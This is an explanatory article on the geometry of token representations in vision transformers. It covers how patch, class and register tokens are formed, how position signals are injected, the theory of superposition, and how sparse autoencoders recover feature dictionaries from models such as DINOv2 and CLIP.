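# Geometry of token representations in vision transformers: how features are packed and how position interacts with them

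## How does a vision transformer turn an image into vectors?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then updates all the lists together in each layer. The design comes from language processing, where a transformer does the same with pieces of text. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. With enough training images, the network matched or beat the convolutional networks that had dominated computer vision. Many larger systems now use vision transformers to process images, including systems that answer questions about photographs.

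Each list of numbers is a vector, and the vector that represents one patch is called a patch token. Between layers, these tokens hold all the information the network has computed about the image. A single token from a photograph of a dog might encode fur, the color brown, the edge of an ear, distance from the camera, and a position near the top left corner. Geometry describes how these properties fit together in one vector and how position affects the others, in terms of which vectors point the same way, which are at right angles, and which are close together.

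### From pixels to tokens

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 splits a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into square patches. In the model's name, "B" stands for "Base", the size of the network, and "16" is the side of a patch in pixels. Since 224 / 16 = 14, the image becomes a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches.

Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total. The network flattens these into a single row and multiplies it by a learned matrix, a step called the patch embedding. In ViT-Base the result also has 768 numbers, but this is a coincidence; ViT-Large, with the same patch size, produces 1,024. Each entry of the resulting vector is a weighted sum over the whole patch, so no entry corresponds to a single pixel.

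The network then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image, and after the last layer it serves as a summary of the whole image. Many newer models add a few register tokens, which are also learned vectors not tied to any patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced them to vision transformers as a place for image-wide information.

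### What the layers do to a token

ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, and each block has two steps, attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all the tokens entering block $\ell$, the block computes

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token to a standard scale before each step processes it. The plus signs mean that each step adds a vector to the token rather than overwriting it. After 12 blocks, a patch token is its original embedding plus 24 added vectors, two from each block. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) takes this way of describing transformers from work on language models. Information that enters the stream early can still be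 there at the end, unless a later addition cancels it. The stream never gets wider, so everything the 12 blocks compute about a patch has to share the same 768 numbers.

Attention moves information between tokens. It runs in parallel units, or heads, of which ViT-B has twelve. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head's output for token $i$ is then

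$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

a weighted average of the value vectors. Queries and keys settle how much each token contributes, and values settle what it contributes. The twelve outputs, 64 numbers each, sit end to end to make 768 again, and one more learned matrix maps the result into the residual stream.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image attention heads average information. In the lowest layers, some heads already draw on most of the image while others draw mainly on nearby patches, and the distance grows with depth. So a patch token in the middle of the network still corresponds to its original patch, but it also contains information gathered from other patches over several blocks.

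The MLP processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token. It widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, narrows it back to 768 and adds the result to the stream. Patches therefore exchange information only through attention. To test what happens without attention, Murphy trained a small model, ViT-Tiny, to recognise the 100 classes of a subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The ordinary version reached 78.2% accuracy. With the attention steps removed, the model could only combine votes from patches that had exchanged no information, and accuracy was 69.2%. The nine-point drop is smaller than one might have guessed. This is one small model on an easy set of classes, but the result suggests that classification accuracy is a rather insensitive measure of what a network represents about spatial layout.

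### Comparing and reading vectors

The later arguments lean on a handful of tools from linear algebra, and a toy case is enough to show all of them. Suppose tokens had three numbers instead of 768, and an image had four patches, with fur on the left and sky on the right:

| Patch | Token |
|---|---|
| Fur, top row | (10, 3, 4) |
| Sky, top row | (−10, 3, 4) |
| Fur, bottom row | (10, −3, −4) |
| Sky, bottom row | (−10, −3, −4) |

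A direction is a vector whose length we ignore, usually by scaling it to length 1. Here the difference between fur and sky lies along the direction (1, 0, 0), and the difference between top and bottom lies along (0, 0.6, 0.8). The second direction spans two entries of the token. Directions in real networks normally span more than one entry, so inspecting entries individually tends to reveal little.

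Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each token above has length √125. The two fur patches have dot product 100 − 9 − 16 = 75, so their cosine similarity is 75/125 = 0.6. The two patches in the top row have a similarity of −0.6. Content outweighs location in this toy example, but the fur patches still have different vectors because their locations differ.

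A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding some chosen directions. The four toy tokens are three-dimensional vectors, but they all lie in one plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such subspaces. It returns the direction along which a set of vectors spreads most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. For the toy tokens, the first component separates fur from sky and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second separates top from bottom and accounts for the remaining 20%.

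In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used PCA in this way on the model of the same name, which Meta trained without labels. They pooled the patch tokens of several related images, took the first three components and displayed them as red, green and blue. Corresponding parts of the pictured objects had the same colour even when pose and style differed. These pictures are persuasive, but they show only three directions out of several hundred.

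The last tool is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property from the token. In the toy case, the dot product with (0, 0.6, 0.8) can serve as a probe for the row, because it gives 5 for both top patches and −5 for both bottom ones. With real tokens, researchers fit the probe on many images and compare its accuracy with chance. On a 14 × 14 grid, chance is 7.1% for predicting a patch's row and 0.5% for predicting its exact position. Darcet and colleagues trained a position probe on DINOv2's patch tokens, and it predicted the exact position correctly for 41.7% of tokens, excluding a small group of outliers.

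A probe can show that a property is decodable from a token, but not where the property came from or whether the network uses it. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this well-known weakness. Answering those two questions requires intervening on the network and observing what changes.

### Why location has to come from outside

Nothing in the blocks as described so far depends on where a patch sits. Shuffle the 196 patches and see what changes. The score between two patches depends on their vectors alone, so every pair keeps its score. The output is a sum, and a sum comes out the same in any order. In matrix form, if $\Pi$ is the reordering, $A$ the table of attention weights and $V$ the values, the shuffled image gives

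$$(\Pi A \Pi^{\top})(\Pi V) = \Pi (A V),$$

which is the old output in the new order. Layer normalisation and the MLP handle tokens one at a time, so they change nothing here, and the argument repeats through all 12 blocks. The class token ends up exactly as it was before the shuffle. A face, and the same face with whole patches moved so that the mouth is above the eyes, would get the same summary and the same label.

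Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without a position signal, so it treated its input as a "bag of patches". It scored 61.4% on a test that gives a linear classifier only five labelled images per class. Versions with a position signal scored between 64.0% and 64.3% across several designs. They suspected that a 14 × 14 grid is so coarse that a network learns its layout equally well from any of these designs. That may explain the similar accuracy, but Mannes and colleagues found that the two designs that matter most today produce networks that differ internally.

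Absolute position embedding (APE) adds a vector specific to its grid location to each patch token once, before the first block. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles set by the patch's row and column, without adding anything to the token itself.

APE was the default for years, but its learned vectors fit only one grid size, so larger images require interpolating between them. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, adapted RoPE to two dimensions and found that it performs much better than APE when test images are larger than training images. Newer models have switched to RoPE because of results like this and its accuracy, without regard to how either method affects the geometry of the tokens.

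### The models that researchers study

The architecture varies little between the well-known vision transformers. What varies is the training goal, and more recently the position signal.

| Family | What training rewards | Position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, DeiT, DeiT-III | Naming the class of a labelled photograph | Learned APE |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP | Matching an image to its caption | Learned APE |
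| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | Filling in the pixels of hidden patches | APE with fixed sine and cosine values |
| DINO | Producing matching class tokens for different crops of one image | Learned APE |
| DINOv2 | The DINO goal, plus predicting the content of hidden patches | Learned APE |
| DINOv3 | The DINOv2 goals, plus stable similarities between patches | RoPE |

The training objective determines which output tokens are trained directly. In the original supervised ViT, the classifier reads only the class token, so patch tokens affect the result only through the information other tokens take from them by attention. DINOv2 trains patch tokens directly. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Both receive the same image, but some patches are hidden from the student, which is trained to match the teacher's output at those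 patches. The resulting patch tokens are good enough to use without fine-tuning for outlining objects or estimating depth, which is one reason so much work on patch geometry uses DINOv2.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) made the geometry of patch tokens part of the training goal. Over a very long training run, they tracked the cosine similarity between one patch and all the others. At 200,000 steps the similarity maps were smooth and local. By 600,000 they were full of irrelevant matches, and the model was getting worse at segmentation while still improving at classification. To fix this, they used Gram anchoring, which penalises the model when the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches in an image drift from those an earlier checkpoint produces. The tokens can change without penalty as long as the angles between them stay the same.

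Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 doesn't isolate the effect of replacing APE with RoPE, because the main DINOv3 model also has 6.7 billion parameters rather than 1.1 billion, larger patches, different training data and the extra penalty. Mannes and colleagues make a fairer comparison between DeiT-III and a RoPE model that Heo and colleagues trained with closely matching methods.

Most of the detailed evidence on token geometry comes from preprints of 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns Base-size models. The model that appears most often is DINOv2-B, which Oquab and colleagues made by distillation, training it to reproduce the outputs of their 1.1-billion-parameter model. Its tokens have 768 numbers, as in ViT-B/16, but its patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 image gives a 16 × 16 grid. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the version with registers, which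 turns an image of this size into 261 vectors: 256 patch tokens, 1 class token and 4 register tokens.

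## How can a vector hold more features than it has dimensions?

A patch token in a Base-size model has 768 numbers, so it could represent at most 768 features if each needed a direction at right angles to all the others. That seems too few for the textures, object parts, edge orientations and positions in the frame that a photograph can contain. Superposition is the proposal that features lie along directions that overlap slightly, and that the overlaps cause little interference because only a few features are present in a patch at once.

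Most of the theory comes from work on language models and very small artificial networks. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the vectors describe, so it also applies to patch tokens if trained vision transformers meet its assumptions, which we can find out only by measurement.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Write $a$ for a patch token, as a row of $d$ numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that

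$$a = zD, \qquad m \gg d, \qquad \max_{i \neq j} |D_i \cdot D_j| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|z\|_0 \le k \ll m.$$

The dictionary $D$ is a table with $m$ rows. Each row $D_i$, called an atom, is a vector of length 1 that stands for one feature. The code $z$ (unrelated to $z_\ell$ in the previous section) has one number per atom, which gives the strength of that feature in this patch. The token is the sum of the atoms weighted by these numbers, $a = \sum_i z_i D_i$.

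The condition $m \gg d$ means that there are many more atoms than dimensions. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. A coherence of 0.1 would put every pair of atoms within six degrees of a right angle. The L0, written $\|z\|_0$, counts the non-zero entries of $z$, so at most $k$ features are present in any one token.

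"Linear" describes only the last step, from features to token. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A network may need many layers to compute whether a patch shows a dog's ear, but the hypothesis is that it then represents the result by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the token.

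Researchers use the name for several slightly different claims, two of which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength to within some tolerance. Neither claim requires low coherence. A linear readout needs the probe for "cat" to be nearly at right angles to the feature vector for "happy", but the feature vectors for "cat" and "happy" can overlap a good deal. Low coherence is a convenient extra assumption because it lets each feature vector serve as its own probe.

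### What packing costs

Suppose we do use the atoms as probes. The readout for feature $i$ is

$$D_i \cdot a = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, (D_i \cdot D_j).$$

The first term is the true strength. The sum is interference, the trace that every other active feature leaves on this readout.

If atoms are unit vectors pointing in random directions, the dot product of two of them typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for $d = 768$. To see why, we can rotate the space so that one atom, $D_i$, lies along the first axis. Its dot product with another atom is then that atom's first entry. The squares of the other atom's $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$.

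When $k$ features are active, all with strength 1, the readout of an absent feature is a sum of $k$ small interference terms with random signs. The terms partly cancel. On average their squares add, so the typical size of the sum is $\sqrt{k/d}$. With eight active features in 768 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{8/768} \approx 0.10$. Readouts are therefore close to 1 for present features and typically within about 0.10 of zero for absent ones.

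A dictionary contains so many absent features that some will have readouts well above the typical noise. With 32,000 atoms, about 42 per dimension, the largest false readout will typically be about 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates present from absent features. With 32 active features, the typical noise doubles to 0.20, the largest false readout reaches about 0.85, and the weakest true one falls to about 0.6, so no threshold can separate them. Whether a threshold works therefore depends far more on how many features are present at once than on how many are in the dictionary.

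These figures treat the interference as normally distributed. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested that approximation on simulated random dictionaries, with 40,000 trials per setting. It closely matched the observed failure rate where failures were rare.

### How far apart can the atoms be?

A well-designed dictionary might beat a random one, but there is a floor. Collect the dot products of all pairs of atoms in an $m \times m$ table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $m$. Since the atoms live in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ of those eigenvalues can differ from zero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all $d$ are equal, and then it is $m^2/d$. Take away the $m$ ones on the diagonal, spread the remainder over the $m(m-1)$ other entries,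 and the average squared overlap is at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of the average, so

$$\max_{i \neq j} |D_i \cdot D_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives along these lines. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.036.

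So the lowest possible coherence is nearly the same as the typical overlap of two random vectors, which means random atoms are, on average, about as well spread as atoms can be. Their coherence is still much higher than this minimum because coherence measures only the worst pair. A dictionary of 32,000 random atoms has 512 million pairs, and the largest overlap among them is roughly 0.21, about six times the typical overlap. A dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if all its pairs overlap by exactly the same amount. A measured coherence well above 0.036 therefore doesn't by itself show meaningful clustering. The fair comparison is with a random dictionary of the same size.

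The same reasoning gives the often-quoted result that the number of nearly orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with dimension. The chance that two random unit vectors overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ vectors form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, some set of $N$ vectors has no pair overlapping by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as $N$ is below $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$. In 768 dimensions, the width of a Base model, this guarantees about 2,200 vectors for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Doubling the dimension squares the count, to 4.7 million. The tolerance matters just as much. In 768 dimensions, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ already allows 32 million vectors, while $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives only seven, far fewer than the 768 exactly orthogonal vectors that the space already contains. At this width, the formula therefore guarantees more vectors than dimensions only if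 the tolerance is fairly loose.

### Toy models of superposition

None of this shows that training leads a network to pack features in this way. Elhage and colleagues built the smallest network in which it could happen. It receives a list $x$ of feature values, squeezes it into fewer numbers, and tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Each column $W_i$ is the direction that the network assigns to feature $i$, so the columns of $W$ play the part of the atoms. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is

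$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the most important features that fit orthogonally at every level of sparsity, much as principal component analysis would.

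In an antipodal pair, two features share one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers the second. This is exact when at most one feature is present, but it fails when both are, because they cancel. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, storing one and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of 0.01. The antipodal pair errs only when both features are present, which happens for one input in 10,000. It then gets both wrong, so its expected squared error is 0.0002. Shi and colleagues calculate that the pair has the lower error whenever the features are present less than half the time.

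The same mechanism explains the larger shapes. When only one feature is active, it produces a false readout for every other feature whose direction is not orthogonal to its own. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so only positive ones cause errors, and a small negative bias $b$ can cancel those when they are weak. Three directions 120° apart in a plane have pairwise dot products of −0.5, so three features fit in two dimensions without error, provided only one is active at a time. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

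When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance together, a feature could be left out, share a dimension, or get one to itself, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. To measure sharing they defined the dimensionality of a feature,

$$D^{\mathrm{frac}}_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

with $\hat W_i$ the direction $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1 and a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores gathered at a few fractions: 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons. The authors themselves thought this neatness was probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model.

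One reason for doubt is that real features don't occur independently. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do windows and doors. In toy models, features that occur together end up at right angles if there is room and side by side if there isn't. With even less room, they merge into a single direction. Features that never occur together end up pointing in opposite directions, where they don't interfere with each other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models on lists of the words that occur in real internet text. Overlap between related features could help these models, since the presence of one feature is evidence for the other. The features formed clusters by meaning and closed loops, especially in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This weakens the idea that features are kept as far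 apart as possible, and images are at least as full of correlations as text.

### Reading the geometry from a spectrum

We can judge the arrangement of five vectors in a plane by eye, but for 32,000 atoms the table of dot products has about a billion entries. Any blocks in the table also disappear if the atoms are reordered. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose working with $F = WW^{\top}$ instead of this table, and call it the frame operator. This matrix is $d \times d$ regardless of the number of features, and reordering the features doesn't change it.

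Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" are an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. Here $F$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2. These are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. Each one measures crowding, since three unit vectors in two dimensions give 3/2 and two in one dimension give 2. Directions that share an eigenvalue form an eigenspace. Features interfere only through their components in the same eigenspace, so "rock", "paper" and "scissors" don't interfere with "heads" and "tails". For a unit vector that lies wholly in one eigenspace, the dimensionality defined by Elhage and colleagues is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair, as before.

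For the toy models, Ivanov and colleagues prove that once features use up all the available capacity, each must lie in a single eigenspace, with the features there spread evenly. This explains the polygons. The proof doesn't extend to trained vision transformers, but one can still compute how a feature's squared length divides among eigenspaces for any weight matrix. This measurement is useful because it retains information about how features are grouped. Some features overlap only to save space, since they never occur together, but other overlap reflects a real relation, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week, which a list of separate atoms would omit.

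### How much width does a linear readout need?

The antipodal pair works because a ReLU can recover each feature from the single number $h = x_1 - x_2$. A linear probe on $h$ can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing from a token.

Linear readouts still matter because most layers start by multiplying each token by a matrix. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions one fixed linear map needs to read all $m$ features within a set tolerance, for every possible combination of $k$ active ones. They found that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice and at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary, so the requirement grows almost with the square of $k$. The upper bound holds because $k$ interfering features add an error of at most $\varepsilon$ when every overlap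 is below $\varepsilon/k$, even if all the errors have the same sign, and random vectors achieve overlaps that small once $d$ is around $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log m$. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the token needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Both requirements grow only logarithmically with the number of features, so Garg and colleagues confirm that a layer can hold exponentially many linearly readable features as long as few are active.

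The quadratic number of dimensions comes from requiring that even the worst combination work, in which all the interference has the same sign. Vompa does not require this. For any set of active features chosen in advance and atoms drawn at random, the signs mostly cancel, and about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough with high probability.

At a realistic size of 32,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with no other noise and a tolerance of 0.5, an argument from coherence alone covers only two active features, because it multiplies the worst overlap, 0.21, by the number of active features. Vompa's bound covers six, with a 1% chance of failure, and the estimate earlier in this section suggests that eight usually work. However, Vompa's bound requires the atoms to be independent of which features are active. In a trained network, training produces the atoms and also responds to which features occur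 together, so real interference could be better or worse than this.

### Storing features and computing with them

So far, we have discussed only how a vector stores features and how they are read back out. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, for instance by combining "fur" and "pointed outline" into "ear". In a vision transformer, the residual stream stores the features, and the MLPs do much of this computation.

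Computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that must output $m'$ new features, such as the logical AND of chosen pairs of inputs. Storing $m'$ features can take as few as about $\log m'$ neurons, but computing them takes at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of features a layer could store but somewhat less than quadruples the number it could compute. The limit applies to a network design that must handle every task of a given kind, and a single specialised task can take fewer neurons.

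A layer can still compute more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of $m$ features with roughly $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. In the basic version of the construction, as Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. The average over all the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether that pair is present. Other pairs also activate some of those neurons, but the average stays reliable when few features are active. The logarithmic factors are enormous at practical sizes, so these results show what is possible in principle, but we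 can infer little from them about a layer with 3,072 neurons.

There is less evidence that training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that computes absolute values with shared neurons. A later experiment seemed to show 50 neurons computing 100 separate functions, but Shi and colleagues review follow-up work that traced the gain to a linear shortcut in the task. When the shortcut was removed and the loss was the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the others. It learned a shared code only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily.

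Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that either superposition does not fully explain how models represent features or equally good models learn different features. Language models with equal parameter counts perform almost equally well whether they are wide and shallow or narrow and deep, although their total numbers of neurons differ. If two such models learn the same features, the one with fewer neurons must pack them more tightly, which requires sparser features. But sparsity is a property of the data, not of the model. The argument holds only if both models are already packed to their limit, which Katta assumes but does not show.

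### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the atoms

In a toy model the atoms are there to inspect. In a trained vision transformer there are only tokens, and both $D$ and $z$ are unknown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large collection of tokens. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) sets out the common TopK version for a frozen vision model. In the notation used here, it computes

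$$u = (a - b)\,W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(u)), \qquad \hat a = zD + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and takes the dot product of the result with each column of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, one per atom. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder sums the corresponding atoms, weighted by these values, and adds $b$ back. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|a - \hat a\|^2$.

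A small example shows why the encoder has its own vectors. Each token has three numbers, there are four atoms, the offsets are zero, and $k = 2$. The token made of three parts "fur" and two parts "brown" is $a = (4.2, 0, 1.6)$.

| Atom | Direction | True strength | Readout with the atom itself | Readout with a trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Brown | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 3.80 | 2.00 |
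| Edge | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Sky | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −1.28 | −1.28 |

If each atom is its own probe, ReLU removes "sky" and TopK removes the false trace of "edge", which leaves the correct two atoms, "fur" and "brown". Their strengths are too high because the two atoms overlap by 0.6, so each inflates the other. The reconstruction is (6.48, 0, 3.04), with a squared error of 7.27. Training can fix this by changing only the probes. The probe (1, 0, −0.75) gives 1 on "fur" and 0 on "brown", and the probe (0, 0, 1.25) gives 0 on "fur" and 1 on "brown". With these probes, the strengths become 3 and 2, and the reconstruction is exact. Garg and colleagues make the same point with "cat" and "happy".

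The TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). Many SAEs instead penalize the sum of the entries of $z$, which also pushes down the strengths of features that are present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) prefers TopK because it avoids this shrinkage and sets the L0 directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of atoms, whether it shows plain sky or a cluttered shelf. BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 8$, it keeps the 8,000 largest values, so tokens use 8 atoms on average, but individual tokens can use more or fewer.

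A single encoder pass only approximates the sparse code that more careful decoders compute in several steps. Vompa compared the two approaches on layer 5 of a Base-size CLIP model, using photographs of pets and 32 active atoms per token. A plain TopK SAE explained 70% of the variance, while versions that repeatedly revise the code to account for the remaining error reached about 76%. Part of what an ordinary SAE misses may therefore be due to its encoder rather than a failure of the linear representation hypothesis, at least in this model.

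However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right atoms. An SAE could replace "fur" and "brown" with a single atom for "brown fur" and lose no accuracy on most photographs of dogs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) identifies conditions under which the true dictionary can be distinguished from others. If the data contain every combination of features, any other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly, and can't be made smaller without using more atoms per input, must use at least twice as many atoms as the true one on some inputs. This result doesn't strictly apply to vision transformers, because photographs don't contain every combination and an SAE reconstructs tokens only approximately.

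## What do patch, class and register tokens contain?

The four atoms in the worked example of a sparse autoencoder had names from the start, but with a real model, people have to name the atoms after training. They look at the images and patches on which an atom fires (has a strength above zero) and decide what these have in common. Much of what follows relies on these interpretations. Changing the image or the network and observing what happens to the atom gives stronger evidence.

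### How features change with depth

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the residual stream throughout a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Annotators labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. Because such labels are subjective, raters also judged 640 randomly chosen items per layer without knowing which were SAE features and which were single neurons. The researchers and 16 participants from outside the field both found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, were harder to interpret than those in early and late layers.

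Early features describe the patch itself. One feature in layer 0, the first layer, detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls inside a single patch. By layer 5, another feature detects the foreheads of many different animals, which requires information from well beyond one patch. In the supervised ViT, colours and lines dominate the early layers, and objects and their parts become more common later.

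Curves show how this happens. Some features in the ViT's early layers respond to a curve at one particular angle, and the set of them covers all angles. To find out what such a feature is built from, the residual replacement model treats SAE features as nodes in a graph and estimates how much each feature $u$ in one layer matters to a feature $d$ in the next:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u').$$

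Here $m$ is the quantity to explain, usually the score of a class, and $u'$ is the median strength of $u$ over the dataset. The product estimates how much $m$ would change, through $d$ alone, if $u$ were set to $u'$. The procedure builds a chain of features, called a circuit. It keeps the few features in the last layer that matter most for $m$, then the features one layer earlier that matter most for those, and so on back to layer 0.

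The circuit for a layer-3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve begins with colour contrasts in layer 0. These combine into a line detector in layer 1, lines combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and curves and lines together produce the layer-3 feature. Earlier work had found very similar steps in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, so the sequence may reflect the structure of images more than the architecture. The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple has features for green in layers 0 to 5, a round shape from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8, and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9.

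Averaged over different sizes, these circuits recover 94% of the class score in the supervised ViT, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, compared with 27% to 30% for randomly chosen features. The evidence for links between layers is weaker. Removing a circuit's features in one layer lowers those in later layers by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

A more practical test concerned misleading cues, such as the graffiti that often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. For each of seven classes, the experimenters used the circuit of a single image to find a feature representing such a cue, then removed that feature from the ViT. The model became better at telling real members of the class from images showing only the cue (the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and overall accuracy barely changed.

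The method averages each feature over all tokens and captures attention only indirectly, through gradients. So it shows which layer a feature appears in, but not which token carries it.

### The 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained one SAE on the individual output tokens of DINOv2-B with registers. They used 1.4 million ImageNet images with 261 tokens each, or roughly 365 million tokens. The dictionary has 32,000 atoms, and BatchTopK keeps eight active per token on average. The reconstruction explains more than 88% of the variance.

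Ordinary SAEs tend to learn different atoms each time they are trained. Fel and colleagues made the dictionary more reproducible by grouping the tokens into 128,000 clusters and requiring every atom to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with positive weights that sum to one. This keeps the atoms within the region that real tokens occupy.

To see which concepts a task uses, they trained a linear probe for the task and rewrote it in terms of atoms. Suppose the probe computes the score for "rabbit" as the dot product of a token with a vector $w$. Since the token is approximately $\sum_i z_i D_i$, the average score over many tokens is

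$$\mathbb{E}[a \cdot w] \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,(D_i \cdot w).$$

Each term is the importance of one concept, its average strength times its alignment with the probe. An atom with average strength 0.02 and a dot product of 5 with $w$ adds 0.1 to the average rabbit score. For a linear probe, these terms account exactly for the average score of the reconstructed tokens. But because the terms are averages, a concept that fires weakly on most tokens can outrank one that is decisive on a few.

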